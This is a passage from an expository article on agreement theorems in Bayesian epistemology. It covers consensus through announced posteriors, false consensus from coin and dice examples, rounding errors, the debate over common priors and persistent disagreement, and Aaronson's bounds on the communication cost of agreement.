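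This test uses only the numbers the agents announce, whereas the betting test for a common prior requires their beliefs in every state. However, the announcement test requires infinitely many numbers. If no agent states a certainty, any finite part of the dialogue is consistent with a common prior, so the record of an actual conversation without stated certainties cannot fail the test.

### Groups that hear only a summary

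Members of a large group may never hear each other's individual opinions. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, receive a summary of everyone's answers and then revise. McKelvey and Page (1983), in *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics*, showed that if agents have a common prior and a suitable summary figure is common knowledge, all their posteriors must be equal. If their partitions are finite, repeatedly publishing the figure and letting them revise produces this common knowledge in finitely many steps. McKelvey and Page suggest that a market price could serve as the summary figure.

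Suppose the referee in the original ticket example publishes only the average of the two posteriors for {3,4}. In state 1 the first average is 5/12. Only states 1 to 4 give this average, so both agents now know that the number is at most 4. In state 4, agent 1's posterior would then rise to 1 and the next average would be 3/4. The referee instead publishes 5/12 again, which rules out state 4, and both agents then have a posterior of 1/3.

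If the average of the agents' posteriors is common knowledge, the agents must agree. Let M again be the smallest commonly known event, let z be P(A given M), and suppose there are k agents. Each agent's posterior averages z over M, so the published average must also be z, and the k posteriors add up to kz in every state of M. The next step is to sum one agent's posterior over the states of M in which A happens, weighting each state by its probability given M. In a cell where her posterior is r, a fraction r of the probability lies in A, so the cell contributes r² times its probability. The sum is therefore the average of her squared posterior over M. Across all k agents, these sums total kz × z = kz², because the posteriors add up to kz in every state and A has probability z given M. But the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average, here z², and equals it only if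 the quantity never varies. Each agent's posterior must therefore equal z throughout M.

Bergin (2001), in *Common Knowledge with Monotone Statistics*, showed that common knowledge of a summary does not in general make the members' individual numbers equal, even if the summary rises whenever any member's number rises.

### Messages along a network

People also pass opinions on privately, from one person to the next. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki (1990) studied groups that communicate in pairs under a protocol, a schedule fixed in advance of who speaks to whom and when. The protocol must be fair, which roughly means that every member can keep influencing every other, directly or through intermediaries. Ménager (2005) reports in *Consensus, communication and knowledge* that they proved the group reaches consensus if the communicated value is convex. Convexity means that the value for a merger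 of two mutually exclusive bodies of information is a weighted average of their two values. Probabilities meet this condition.

The weaker condition in Cave and Bacharach's theorem, a version of the sure-thing principle, does not guarantee consensus under every protocol. Krasucki proved in 1996 that the condition does guarantee consensus if the protocol contains no cycle. Ménager showed that agents who tell each other which action maximises their expected utility reach consensus under any fair protocol.

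Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv considered agents who watch their neighbours' actions in every round. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) presents the result for a network in which a chain of observation connects every agent to every other, in both directions. Each agent chooses the action that looks best at the time, and all have the same utility function.

The proof relies on imitation. An agent who has seen a neighbour's action can copy it in the next round, so his expected utility in that round is at least as high as the neighbour's in the current one. His own expected utility never falls as he learns more. Following these comparisons around the network and back to the start shows that everyone's expected utility converges to the same value. A neighbour's final action must therefore also be optimal for the agent who observes it, given what he knows. If he has only one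 optimal action, his final action must be the same as the neighbour's. When the action is to state a probability and the penalty is the squared error, the only optimal action is to state one's posterior, so all agents' beliefs converge to the same value.

Agents who are indifferent between actions may continue to act differently. For example, one doctor may operate while another waits if both consider the options equally good. Mossel and Tamuz credit Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille with correcting an error in Gale and Kariv's proof and extending the result to agents who act strategically. They also show that in a finite model with n agents and M possible combinations of private observations, all actions settle within M × n rounds, and no agent changes action more than M times.

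### Consensus without common knowledge

Two agents can state the same number before it is common knowledge that they agree, and such a consensus may not last. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a public dialogue that runs 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Agent 1's first announcement reveals nothing, but each of the next three rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain. After the fourth, agent 1 has learned enough to change its number to 3/4, and agent 2 then does the same.

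In a network, even a lasting consensus may not be common knowledge. The imitation argument requires each agent to know what the neighbours do, but not what distant members do or what anyone knows about anyone else. Contrary to earlier claims, Tsakas and Voorneveld (2007) showed in *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* that private messages under a fair protocol may not make the members' signals common knowledge. The signals do become common knowledge if each speaker also passes on the most recent signal she knows of from every member.

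But consensus can fail when the protocol itself is not common knowledge. In the ticket example, agent 1's second announcement of 1/3 lets agent 2 exclude state 4 only because she knows that he heard her say 1/2. If she thinks there is an even chance that he missed it, state 4 keeps half its weight and she moves only to 1.5/3.5 = 3/7, not to 1/3. Tsakas and Voorneveld (2011), in *On consensus through communication without a commonly known protocol*, proved that even very slight differences in what agents know about the protocol can prevent them from ever reaching consensus.

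## Why the agreed belief can differ from the pooled one

Two agents can settle a disagreement directly, by telling each other what they have observed, or indirectly, by exchanging posteriors as in the dialogues above. Direct communication leads to the pooled-information posterior, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that indirect communication can lead the agents to agree on a different one.

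The indirect method is attractive because it can be much quicker. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) imagine an expert on past economic trends and an expert on current monetary policy who want to estimate next year's unemployment rate. Telling each other everything they had learned would take years, whereas stating an estimate takes a few seconds.

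### Two coins and two dice

Suppose that two agents each toss a fair coin in private, then announce their probability that the results differ. Each agent says 1/2, because the other coin is equally likely to match his own or not. Neither announcement rules anything out, because each agent would have said 1/2 after either result. Their posteriors are common knowledge before they speak, and they can repeat "1/2" forever. Yet the two results together determine the answer. If agent 1 said that his coin had landed heads, agent 2 would know whether the results differed.

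Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus. The agents' belief of 1/2 is not a mistake, since two fair coins differ half the time, but it makes no use of what they have seen. In information theory, a yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. Each coin alone provides zero bits about the event, while the two together provide the whole bit. Signals that provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone are called informational complements. Later work found conditions on the signals that rule out false consensus.

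Paying the agents for useful information would not help. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a prediction market that uses a logarithmic score to reward each trader for improving on the current forecast. They show that a trader's expected payment equals the amount of information her trade adds to what is already public. If the market forecast is 1/2, neither coin adds information on its own, so neither agent can expect to profit by changing the forecast.

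Dice give a similar result. Each agent privately rolls a fair die, and the event is that the numbers match. Whatever number an agent rolls, the other die has a 1/6 chance of matching it, so both agents say 1/6 and never change their estimate, although the pooled-information posterior is either 0 or 1. Frongillo and colleagues measure inaccuracy by the average squared distance from the pooled posterior. This inaccuracy is 1/4 for the coins and 5/36, or about 0.14, for the dice. It is lower for the dice only because the numbers usually don't match, and 1/6 is then close to the pooled posterior of 0.

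### How a dialogue gets stuck

In both examples the announcements carry no information. A dialogue can also make progress for several rounds and then get stuck. Suppose the event is that the two fair dice sum to 7 or 8, and that agent 1 has rolled a 3 and agent 2 a 4.

| Speaker | Announcement | Rolls ruled out | Agent 1's possible rolls | Agent 2's possible rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | his 1, where he would have said 1/6 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
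| Agent 2 | 2/5 | her 1 and 6, where she would have said 1/5 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 5 |
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | his 2 and 6, where he would have said 1/4 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Agent 2 | 2/3 | her 2 and 5, where she would have said 1/3 | 3 to 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | his 4, where he would have said 1 | 3 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | none | 3 or 5 | 3 or 4 |

The dice add up to 7, so the pooled posterior is 1, but the agents settle on 1/2. Four pairs of rolls are still publicly possible at the end, with these pooled posteriors:

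| | Agent 2 rolled 3 | Agent 2 rolled 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 rolled 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 rolled 5 | 1 | 0 |

This is the two-coin example again. Agent 1 knows the row and agent 2 knows the column, but every row and every column averages 1/2. If agent 2 speaks first, the grid in the previous section ends in the same pattern, and the agents agree on 1/2.

One can draw such a table for any dialogue, with a row for each of agent 1's cells that is still possible and a column for each of agent 2's. Agent 1's posterior is the average of the entries in his row, weighted by their probabilities, and agent 2's is the same kind of average over her column. The dialogue ends when all these averages are equal, and their common value is the belief on which the agents agree. The pooled posterior is the single entry where the true row and the true column cross. The entries can differ even when the averages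 are equal, so the agreed belief can differ from the pooled one.

The dialogue about the dice also moved away from the pooled answer in its last rounds, from 2/3 to 1/2. Frongillo and colleagues show that an agent's expected squared distance from the pooled posterior never increases as a conversation continues. But this is an average over all possible rolls, and the distance can increase in a particular conversation. If agent 1 had rolled a 4, his third announcement would have been 1, and the agents would have reached the pooled answer.

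### Why exact ties are rare

Like the long dialogues in the previous section, these failures depend on exact ties between posteriors. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, with probability 1, agents settle in one step and then hold the pooled-information posterior. Here "probability 1" means that if the probabilities of the states were picked at random from a continuous range, the chance of picking a prior for which the exchange fails would be zero.

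For two of an agent's cells, C and D, to produce the same posterior for an event A, the prior must satisfy

P(A and C) / P(C) = P(A and D) / P(D).

Almost any small change to the prior makes this equation false, just as a point chosen at random in a square almost never falls exactly on a given line. An agent with finitely many cells has finitely many pairs of cells, so almost every prior produces no such ties, except between two cells in which the event is certain or two in which it is impossible. Those cells tie under every prior, but their ties don't make the agreed belief differ from the pooled one, because an agent who correctly says 0 or 1 has already given the pooled answer.

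Without ties, agent 1's first number identifies his cell. Agent 2 combines that cell with her own and announces the pooled posterior, which is the probability of the event given everything either of them has observed. Agent 1 therefore adopts her number, even though he may still not know what she saw.

To see how this works, suppose both dice are very slightly unfair, each with the following chances, and the event is again that the numbers match.

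| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 17.0% |

Before rolling, both agents assign a probability of about 16.67% to a match, almost the same as for fair dice. If agent 1 rolls a 3, his posterior is the chance that the other die also shows a 3, so he announces 16.6%. He would announce this number only after rolling a 3, so agent 2 knows his roll. She answers 100% if she also rolled a 3 and 0% otherwise. With fair dice, both agents would keep announcing 1/6 forever.

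The coin example is just as sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If agent 1's coin lands heads 51% of the time and agent 2's is fair, agent 1 still says 1/2 whatever he sees. But agent 2 says 51% if she has tails and 49% if she has heads, so agent 1 can work out how her coin landed and then knows both results.

Ties may not be rare in practice, because real problems don't come from priors drawn at random. People make dice and coins as fair as they can, and cryptographers create exact ties on purpose. In a one-time pad, for example, each bit of the coded message shows whether the corresponding bits of the original message and a random key differ. If a bit of the original message was equally likely to be 0 or 1, someone who has only the key and someone who has only the coded message will each give both values probability 1/2, but they can work out the bit by combining what they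 have.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) suggests that ties need not matter, because one can treat two signals that produce the same posterior as a single signal. This is harmless in that paper's setting, where the agents' signals are independent given the outcome. In the coin example, treating heads and tails as one signal would discard the only information the other agent could use.

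### What rounding and small errors do

Even without exact ties, the result requires agents to announce their posteriors exactly. Suppose the agents with the nearly fair dice announce whole percentages, rounding 16.5 up. Agent 1 now says 16% if he rolled a 1 and 17% otherwise.

Suppose he says 17%. Agent 2 learns only that his roll was from 2 to 6, which had a probability of 83.6%. If she rolled a 1, she says 0%, which is correct. If she rolled a 3, her posterior is 16.6/83.6, or 19.9%. For every roll from 2 to 6, her posterior is between 19.7% and 20.4%, so she says 20%. Agent 1 then learns only that she did not roll a 1, and he also says 20%. Neither can learn anything more from further announcements, so the dialogue ends at 20% although the pooled posterior is 0 or 1. It ends this way whenever both agents roll a number from 2 to 6, which happens about 70% of the time.

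A more careful speaker could add a decimal place, which would be enough with these dice. But whole percentages have only 101 possible values, so they can distinguish at most 101 observations, and each extra decimal place multiplies this number by only about ten. If the speaker has read a long report, a single probability would need a great many digits to identify it among the enormous number of possible reports. Those digits would be a code for the report and would have little to do with how likely the event is. Agent 1's 16.6% already works this way. It hardly differs from 16.7% as an opinion about the event, but a listener who knows the dice can infer from it that Agent 1 rolled a 3.

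Rounded messages are much better at producing agreement than at producing the pooled answer. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson has agents say only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard the conversation but has no private information. He proved that such messages still bring the agents close to agreement with high probability, but he deliberately left aside whether their estimates are accurate. Suppose the agents with the nearly fair dice want to agree to within two percentage points. Under Aaronson's rule, each calls an estimate close if it is within half a point of the outsider's 16.67%. Their estimates meet this condition whatever they roll, so the agents meet their target from the start and learn nothing about whether their rolls match.

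The listener must also reason exactly. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* assumes common knowledge that all the agents are fully rational Bayesians, because this lets them infer the signal behind a forecast. A listener who makes a small error can end up worse off than one who does not try to infer the signal. Suppose that agent 2 has swapped the chances of rolling a 3 and a 4, and thinks that agent 1 uses the same figures. He rolls a 3 and says 16.6%. She takes this to mean a 4, and since she has rolled a 4 herself, she answers 100%. He takes her answer to mean that she has a 3. Both are now certain that their numbers match, although he has a 3 and she has a 4. An error of a tenth of a percentage point has produced a completely wrong consensus, whereas agents with fair dice would have stayed at 1/6.

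Calculating the number precisely enough can itself be hard. An agent who estimated the chance of rolling a 3 by simulating the die would need more than half a million simulated rolls to reduce the standard error to 0.05 percentage points, half the gap between neighbouring rolls. Aaronson faced a related problem with agents who estimate their posteriors by random sampling. An estimate may lie on a "knife-edge" between two messages, so that a tiny error changes which one the agent sends. He solved this by having the agents add random noise to their messages, which makes small errors unimportant and still allows approximate agreement. But the noise also hides small differences between posteriors, and with the nearly fair dice those differences contain all the information.

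### Evidence that may overlap

Ties also arise when two agents may have seen the same evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. A referee tosses the coin twice and shows each agent one toss, chosen at random and separately for each. Each agent knows which toss they saw, but not which one the other saw. Both agents estimate the probability that the coin favours heads.

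Both agents see heads, so each has a posterior of 90%. Agent 1 announces it, and agent 2 learns that he saw heads too. She does not know whether he saw the same toss as she did or a different one, and each was equally likely beforehand. If the coin favours heads, the probability that both agents see heads is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.855,

where the first term covers the case of a single shared toss and the second covers two different ones. If the coin favours tails, the probability is

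0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.055.

Her posterior is therefore 0.855/(0.855 + 0.055), or about 94%. When she announces it, agent 1 learns that she saw heads, makes the same calculation and also says 94%, which ends the dialogue.

If the agents had told each other which toss they saw, they would have reached a different posterior. If they saw the same toss, their joint evidence is one head, and the pooled posterior is 90%. If they saw different tosses, their joint evidence is two heads, and the pooled posterior is 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

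| | Agent 2 saw the first toss | Agent 2 saw the second toss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 saw the first toss | 90% | 99% |
| Agent 1 saw the second toss | 99% | 90% |

The agents are stuck for the same reason as in the two-coin example. Knowing which toss agent 1 saw is informative about the coin's bias only if one also knows which toss agent 2 saw. The agreed 94% is a weighted average of the two pooled answers. The 90% answer, which applies if both agents saw the same toss, gets a weight of about 55%. Two views of the same toss always match, so both agents seeing heads makes a shared toss slightly more likely.

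The agents lose much less here than in the earlier examples, since 94% is within about five percentage points of either pooled answer. But this kind of tie seems much more likely to occur outside games of chance. Two doctors who have each read one trial of a drug may give the same opinion whether they read the same trial or two equally good ones. A slight difference in quality between the trials would in theory affect the probabilities they state and reveal which trial each had read, but few doctors could state a probability that precisely, and naming the trial would be easier.

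In this example, the dialogue reaches the pooled posterior if and only if the agents' first opinions conflict. Suppose that agent 2 saw tails. When agent 1 says 90%, she knows that he saw heads, so they must have seen different tosses. One head and one tail support 50%, so she announces 50%, which is also the pooled posterior.

The agents who both saw heads agreed before either spoke, yet the conversation took them from 90% to 94%. Agent 2 could not be sure that agent 1 had also seen heads, so his statement gave her new information even though it matched her own number. As in the earlier dialogue that stayed at 1/4 before moving to 3/4, their agreement was not yet common knowledge. Conversation can move nearly equal posteriors much further than this. Aaronson warns that agents may nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently. With the nearly fair dice, this happens almost at once.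 Agent 2 starts within half a percentage point of agent 1, but answers 0% or 100% after he says 16.6%.

People who use a conversation only to find a compromise would miss the gain from combining their evidence. Kong and Schoenebeck describe a popular model, due to Morris DeGroot, in which agents repeatedly move to a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. Two such agents who start at 90% stay at 90%, because an average can't exceed the highest number in it. Agents who instead treated every opinion as independent evidence would move to 99%, which is too high if they saw the same evidence. They may not know whether their evidence overlaps, as may also happen with copies of one language model that have read the same documents. In that case, the best they can do is weigh both possibilities and say 94%.

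## The dispute over common priors and persistent disagreement

The agents in the examples so far always end up agreeing, even if on a poor answer, but people often do not. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson list what they take to be common experience: almost any two people can quickly find a subject they disagree about, long discussions often drive them further apart, and clever people seem to disagree as much as anyone else. If this is right, ordinary people must violate some assumption of the agreement theorems.

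Disagreement may persist because people lack common knowledge, since most conversations stop before the speakers have drawn every inference. But Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that even in an unfinished conversation, neither of two Bayesians with a common prior can publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below her own. In an example from Aaronson, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice answers 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Bob's next estimate might be 85% or 95%, but it should average 90%, whereas most people would expect him to say 10% or 15%.

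Aaronson presents this as Alice's own expectation, which goes slightly too far, because the result concerns only public predictions. In the ticket example, when the ticket is number 1, agent 1 says 1/3. Given what is public at that point, the ticket could be any number from 1 to 6. Agent 2 will say 1/2 for four of those tickets and 0 for the other two, an average of 1/3. Agent 1 privately knows that she will say 1/2. But if he told her that he expected her to say more than 1/3, she would infer that his cell was {1,2,3} and say 1/3, making his prediction false.

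Real people can successfully predict which way others will disagree with them. In Cowen and Hanson's example, John thinks a car is six years old and Mary thinks it is three, and she can usually predict that his next estimate will still be above three. Lack of time does not explain this, and Aaronson found that agreement takes fewer messages than he had expected.

Cowen and Hanson also reject lying and ignorance of the theorems as explanations, since people who disagree rarely feel that they are lying, and people who learn about the theorems keep disagreeing. Bias is not enough by itself either, because a chief executive can correct for the bias in her subordinates' reports, and a person who suspected bias in her own first impressions could do the same. The remaining explanations are that people have different priors, cannot do the calculations, or are not really trying to find the truth.

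### Whether rational people must share a prior

Aumann shared Harsanyi's view that people's beliefs should differ only because their information differs. Cowen and Hanson illustrate the appeal of this view with jurors. If two jurors heard the same evidence but reached different probabilities of guilt because of a personal trait unrelated to the crime, we would trust their verdict less.

The economists Stephen Morris (1995) and Faruk Gul (1998) did not find the argument compelling. Gul questioned what a common prior means when the agents have always had their private information. In such a model, nobody ever held the prior. It describes what an agent would believe if she knew only that the true state was one of those in the model, and it is not obvious why two people's hypothetical beliefs should match.

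Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, reports that Aumann replied to Gul in 1998 that common priors follow from common knowledge of rationality. This reply works only if a given body of evidence supports exactly one rational belief, which his critics doubt. The betting test described earlier gives a better account of what a common prior means, because it depends only on the agents' present beliefs, but it does not show that rational people must pass it.

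Cowen and Hanson attribute another argument to Morris and to Douglas Bernheim. A game can have several equilibria, each with its own expectations about what people will do. For example, drivers could all keep to the left or all keep to the right. This seems to allow for different priors. Cowen and Hanson reply that the players would still agree within any one equilibrium.

The view furthest from Harsanyi and Aumann's treats a prior as something like a taste, which nobody can criticise. Cowen and Hanson object that evidence seldom settles a question completely, so if every prior were acceptable, almost every belief would be too. Someone who believed in ghosts on Monday, disbelieved on Tuesday and believed again on Wednesday could claim to have had a new prior each day. Most people would call that irrational, so they must accept some limits on priors. However, one can require each person to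 be consistent over time without requiring different people to share a prior.

Aaronson challenges that middle position by asking what made the neighbours' priors differ. If it was having different kindergarten teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and only their information has differed since. If the argument is taken back to conception, only differences in DNA remain. But the argument assumes that every influence acts as evidence, and a charismatic teacher may change a child's beliefs without giving the child anything to condition on. If so, the neighbours did not come to differ by Bayesian updating, and their shared starting point does not show that they should agree now.

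### What people must believe about the source of their priors

In a 2006 paper, Hanson approaches the question through each person's beliefs about where her prior came from. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. For illustration, suppose astronomer 1's prior assigns a 70% probability to an infinite universe and astronomer 2's assigns 30%.

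Astronomer 1 can imagine a position in which he does not yet know which priors the two of them will receive. Hanson calls his probabilities in that position a pre-prior. They cover both the size of the universe and the assignment of priors. Hanson then proposes a condition called pre-rationality, under which the astronomer's actual prior must be what he would get by updating his pre-prior on the assignment. If q is his pre-prior, p1 his prior and p2 his colleague's, then for any event E,

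q(E given that the priors are p1 and p2) = p1(E).

Suppose astronomer 1 believes that he and his colleague were just as likely to receive each other's priors as their own, whatever the size of the universe. Learning who received which prior would then give him no evidence about that size, so q must give an infinite universe the same probability under both assignments. But pre-rationality requires 70% under the actual assignment and 30% under the swapped one. He must therefore give up at least one of pre-rationality, his belief about the swap, and a prior that differs from his colleague's.

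If he keeps the condition and his 70%, he must believe that the assignment of priors depended on the universe. Suppose he considers the two assignments equally likely overall. By Bayes' rule, he must then think that he had a 70% chance of receiving the 70% prior if the universe is infinite, but only a 30% chance if it is finite. Astronomer 2 must think that the actual assignment had a 30% chance if the universe is infinite and a 70% chance if it is finite. Each thinks that his own prior was correlated with the truth, and that his colleague's prior contains no further information about it.

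These beliefs conflict with ordinary science. If a gene made people optimistic, a child would be no more likely to inherit it when optimism was justified, and her brother would have had the same chance of inheriting it. Hanson concludes that people who accept such an account of their origins should have the same prior.

The derivation is short and sound, so the argument depends on the pre-rationality condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's paper, describes this condition as treating the details of one's creation like an update. The essay concludes that the argument is not clearly right, but that it gives a strong reason for common priors if it is right.

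To test Hanson's pre-rationality condition, suppose an engineer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will start with a 70% or a 30% prior for water on a distant planet, and then tells the robot about the toss. The robot cannot satisfy the condition and also believe that the coin had nothing to do with the planet. It could give up its prior, but the condition does not determine a replacement, only that it be the same however the coin landed. Two such robots might choose different replacements, and the same question would arise about where those came from.

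Hanson uses an example from William Talbott to show why a belief's accidental origin should worry us. A man firmly believes that fleas sing, then learns that an experimenter altered his brain to make him believe it. He should surely drop the belief, but he can do so because he knows other things about fleas and sound. Someone who discovers that accidents shaped all her starting assumptions has nothing else to judge them by. The argument is therefore most convincing for particular convictions with a known, irrelevant cause, and weaker for a whole prior. It has also attracted little attention; in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson counted 17 citations twelve years after publication.

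### Self-favouring beliefs

Cowen and Hanson point out that people can hold far more detailed opinions than DNA could encode. But DNA might encode the belief that one reasons better than other people. Mood, the wording of a question and other accidents push people towards different first opinions, and this belief would then lead each of them to keep their own opinion. Surveys they cite suggest that such beliefs are common. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field.

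Suppose John and Mary each believe, without evidence, that they reason better than the other. John accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have favoured Mary. His prior therefore favours whichever person he happens to be. Cowen and Hanson say this violates "indexical independence", since how well John reasons depends on things like his training and intelligence, not on whether he is the one asking.

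Cowen and Hanson ask whether people approve of self-favouring priors, rather than trying to prove that such priors are irrational. As evidence, they use the ways people criticise each other. People object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a school administrator favours his own son for an award. Cowen and Hanson infer that people condemn self-favouring beliefs in others while holding such beliefs themselves. They call the resulting disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break standards they apply to others, usually without noticing, and not that people lie.

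Cowen and Hanson note that academics who accept their argument still disagree with each other, which suggests to them that truth is not most people's main aim. Self-deception would explain why people fail to notice this about themselves. A salesman, for example, is more persuasive if he thinks he likes his product for its features rather than because he sells it.

A rough calculation supports Cowen and Hanson's view that honest truth-seekers are rare. Suppose a fraction f of N people are truth-seekers who understand the theory and do not favour themselves, and each person has C long conversations with randomly chosen others. About f²CN/2 pairs of such truth-seekers should then have met and stopped disagreeing on matters where self-favouring beliefs play a part. With two billion people, a hundred conversations each and one such truth-seeker in ten thousand, that gives about 1,000 pairs. Cowen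 and Hanson know of none, apart from possible cases among cults or fans. But a thousand such pairs could easily go unnoticed, because two people who quietly agree attract little attention.

The inference from criticism to claims about priors is also doubtful. Someone who criticises the judge may think that he will weigh the evidence badly, whatever his prior. An academic who accepts Aumann's theorem may keep disagreeing with her colleagues because she doubts that they are Bayesians. She could be wrong about them and still be seeking the truth.

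### Reasoners who make mistakes

Nobody can do all the calculations of an ideal Bayesian. Hanson therefore studied "Bayesian wannabes", agents who want to reason like Bayesians with a common prior but make computational errors. In his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* (1998), the errors can take any form and vary with the state of the world. He requires only that the agents be "savvy", meaning that they take account of some easily computed consequences of making errors.

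A simplified version of the argument uses the averages from Aumann's proof. Two jurors have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that juror 1 puts the probability of guilt at 80% and juror 2 at 60%. Let M again be the smallest commonly known event, and let z percent be the probability of guilt given M. Without errors, each juror's posterior would average z percent over M. Juror 1's average error is therefore 80 − z points, and juror 2's is 60 − z. Even if nobody can calculate z, the two average errors must differ by 20 points.

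Suppose the jurors also meet two consistency conditions. First, a juror who thinks her estimates are on average five points too high lowers them by five, so neither juror expects her own estimates to be wrong in a particular direction. Second, each juror's opinions about the errors fit her opinion about guilt. Juror 1 must then think that juror 2's estimates are on average 20 points too low, while juror 2 thinks that juror 1's are 20 points too high. Their disagreement about guilt therefore implies an equally large disagreement about average error.

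Average error is the same in every state in M because it takes all of those states into account. A juror therefore doesn't need private information about the crime to work it out. Even her knowledge that she slept badly is part of the state, and the average also covers the states in which she slept well. Hanson compares this to two people who use 3.14 and 22/7 for pi. They could settle their difference with a better calculation, but not with a new witness. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) concludes more generally that such disagreements are not fundamentally about differing information.

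This result does not make disagreement between limited reasoners irrational. The average error can be calculated in principle, but that might be as hard as solving the original problem. Both jurors could be honest and still have no way to find out whose method is worse.

### Equally competent reasoners

The philosopher David Christensen is a prominent defender of conciliationism, the view that someone who learns that an equally competent person disagrees with them should move at least some way towards that person's opinion. Unlike Aumann's theorem, conciliationism does not require a common prior.

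However, the theorem does not support it as a general rule. In the ticket example, the same two first opinions lead to 1/3 with ticket 1 and to 1 with ticket 4, and the second value is outside the range of those opinions. So equal competence alone does not determine how far a Bayesian should move.

A standard objection to conciliationism is that it undermines itself. Most philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist who regards them as her equals should become less confident in it. Aumann's theorem avoids this problem because it is a mathematical result, not a rule for responding to disagreement. But anyone who cites the theorem as a reason to give way must defend its assumptions about the people involved, and philosophers and economists disagree about those too.

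### Experiments with people

In *Public and Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) ran an experiment to test a version of their earlier theory about groups that repeatedly hear a summary of everyone's answers. In this version, the summary describes people's actions, and perfect Bayesians end up pooling all their information. The subjects behaved roughly as the model predicted, but they drew inferences less efficiently and pooled only part of what they knew. Ties like those between the two coins cannot explain this shortfall, because perfect Bayesians in the same setting would have pooled everything.

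Cowen and Hanson cite a later experiment by Hanson and William Nelson as evidence that people can publicly predict the direction in which others will disagree with them, which Bayesians with a common prior could not do.

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, studied why disagreement persists. They first showed that opinions can diverge when people must form a single opinion from two kinds of information, as when a buyer combines a car's safety and price into one rating. They then gave subjects enough information to reach agreement, but the subjects still disagreed. The subjects used information they received directly but discounted the same sort of information when they had to infer it from other people's actions. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that commonly known disagreement may result from too much scepticism about other people's decision-making.

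This explanation requires neither different priors nor self-deception, although a person who overrates her own reasoning would probably be sceptical in the same way. Some scepticism is also sensible, since a single misread announcement made both agents with the nearly fair dice certain of something false. People who know that others make such mistakes have good reason to give less weight to an observation they infer than to one they see themselves.

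## How many messages agreement takes, from 2005

People may fail to agree because they doubt each other's reasoning or because they lack time. Two agents who told each other everything they knew would agree, but this could take years. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson (2004) recalls that he started thinking about why people disagree because of Hanson's home page. He first conjectured that reaching agreement might require absurdly long conversations, so that even honest, rational people could keep disagreeing. In 2005 he published a proof that the conversations need not be absurdly long.

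The earlier results had left his conjecture open because their limit on the number of informative announcements grows with the number of cells. If each agent has observed the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions (50 bits), each partition has 2^50 cells, and the limit is more than two quadrillion announcements.

### Agreement within a tolerance

Aaronson asked only for approximate agreement. Let p1 and p2 be the agents' posteriors after some message. For a tolerance ε and a failure chance δ, the agents (ε, δ)-agree if

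P(|p1 − p2| > ε) ≤ δ.

The probability is taken over the common prior, so it covers every state and every way the conversation might go. If ε and δ are both 1/4, the agents have at least a 75% chance of being within 25 percentage points of each other. Aaronson remarks that the world would be very different if any two people could get this close after an hour's talk about rising sea levels.

This standard allows disagreements that are small or improbable. The agents with a hundred tickets in the earlier example needed 18 informative announcements to agree exactly. But before they speak, agent 1's posterior is 1/10, and agent 2's is 1/11 unless the ticket is number 100. Their posteriors are within one percentage point of each other with probability 0.99, so they already (0.01, 0.01)-agree.

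The guarantee depends on the prior. If both agents considered the true state extremely unlikely, their estimates may still be far apart after the stated number of messages. Aaronson conjectured that guaranteeing approximate agreement in every state can require a number of bits proportional to the amount each agent knows. His standard also covers only whether the agents agree with each other, and later researchers asked when the estimate they agree on is accurate.

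### The mean-square argument

Aaronson proved that two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their posteriors will (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. The limit does not depend on how many states there are or how much the agents have observed. It also holds for estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1.

The proof follows the mean square of an agent's posterior, which is the average of the squared posterior over all states, weighted by the prior. Suppose agent 1 announces a, and agent 2's posterior after hearing it is b. Consider all the states in which agent 1 would have announced a. The event has probability a given that set. Agent 2's new cells divide the set into smaller pieces, so her posteriors across it must also average to a. Therefore, within the set,

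average of (b − a)² = average of b² − 2a × (average of b) + a² = average of b² − a².

Averaging this over everything agent 1 might have announced gives

mean square of b = mean square of a + mean square of the gap between them.

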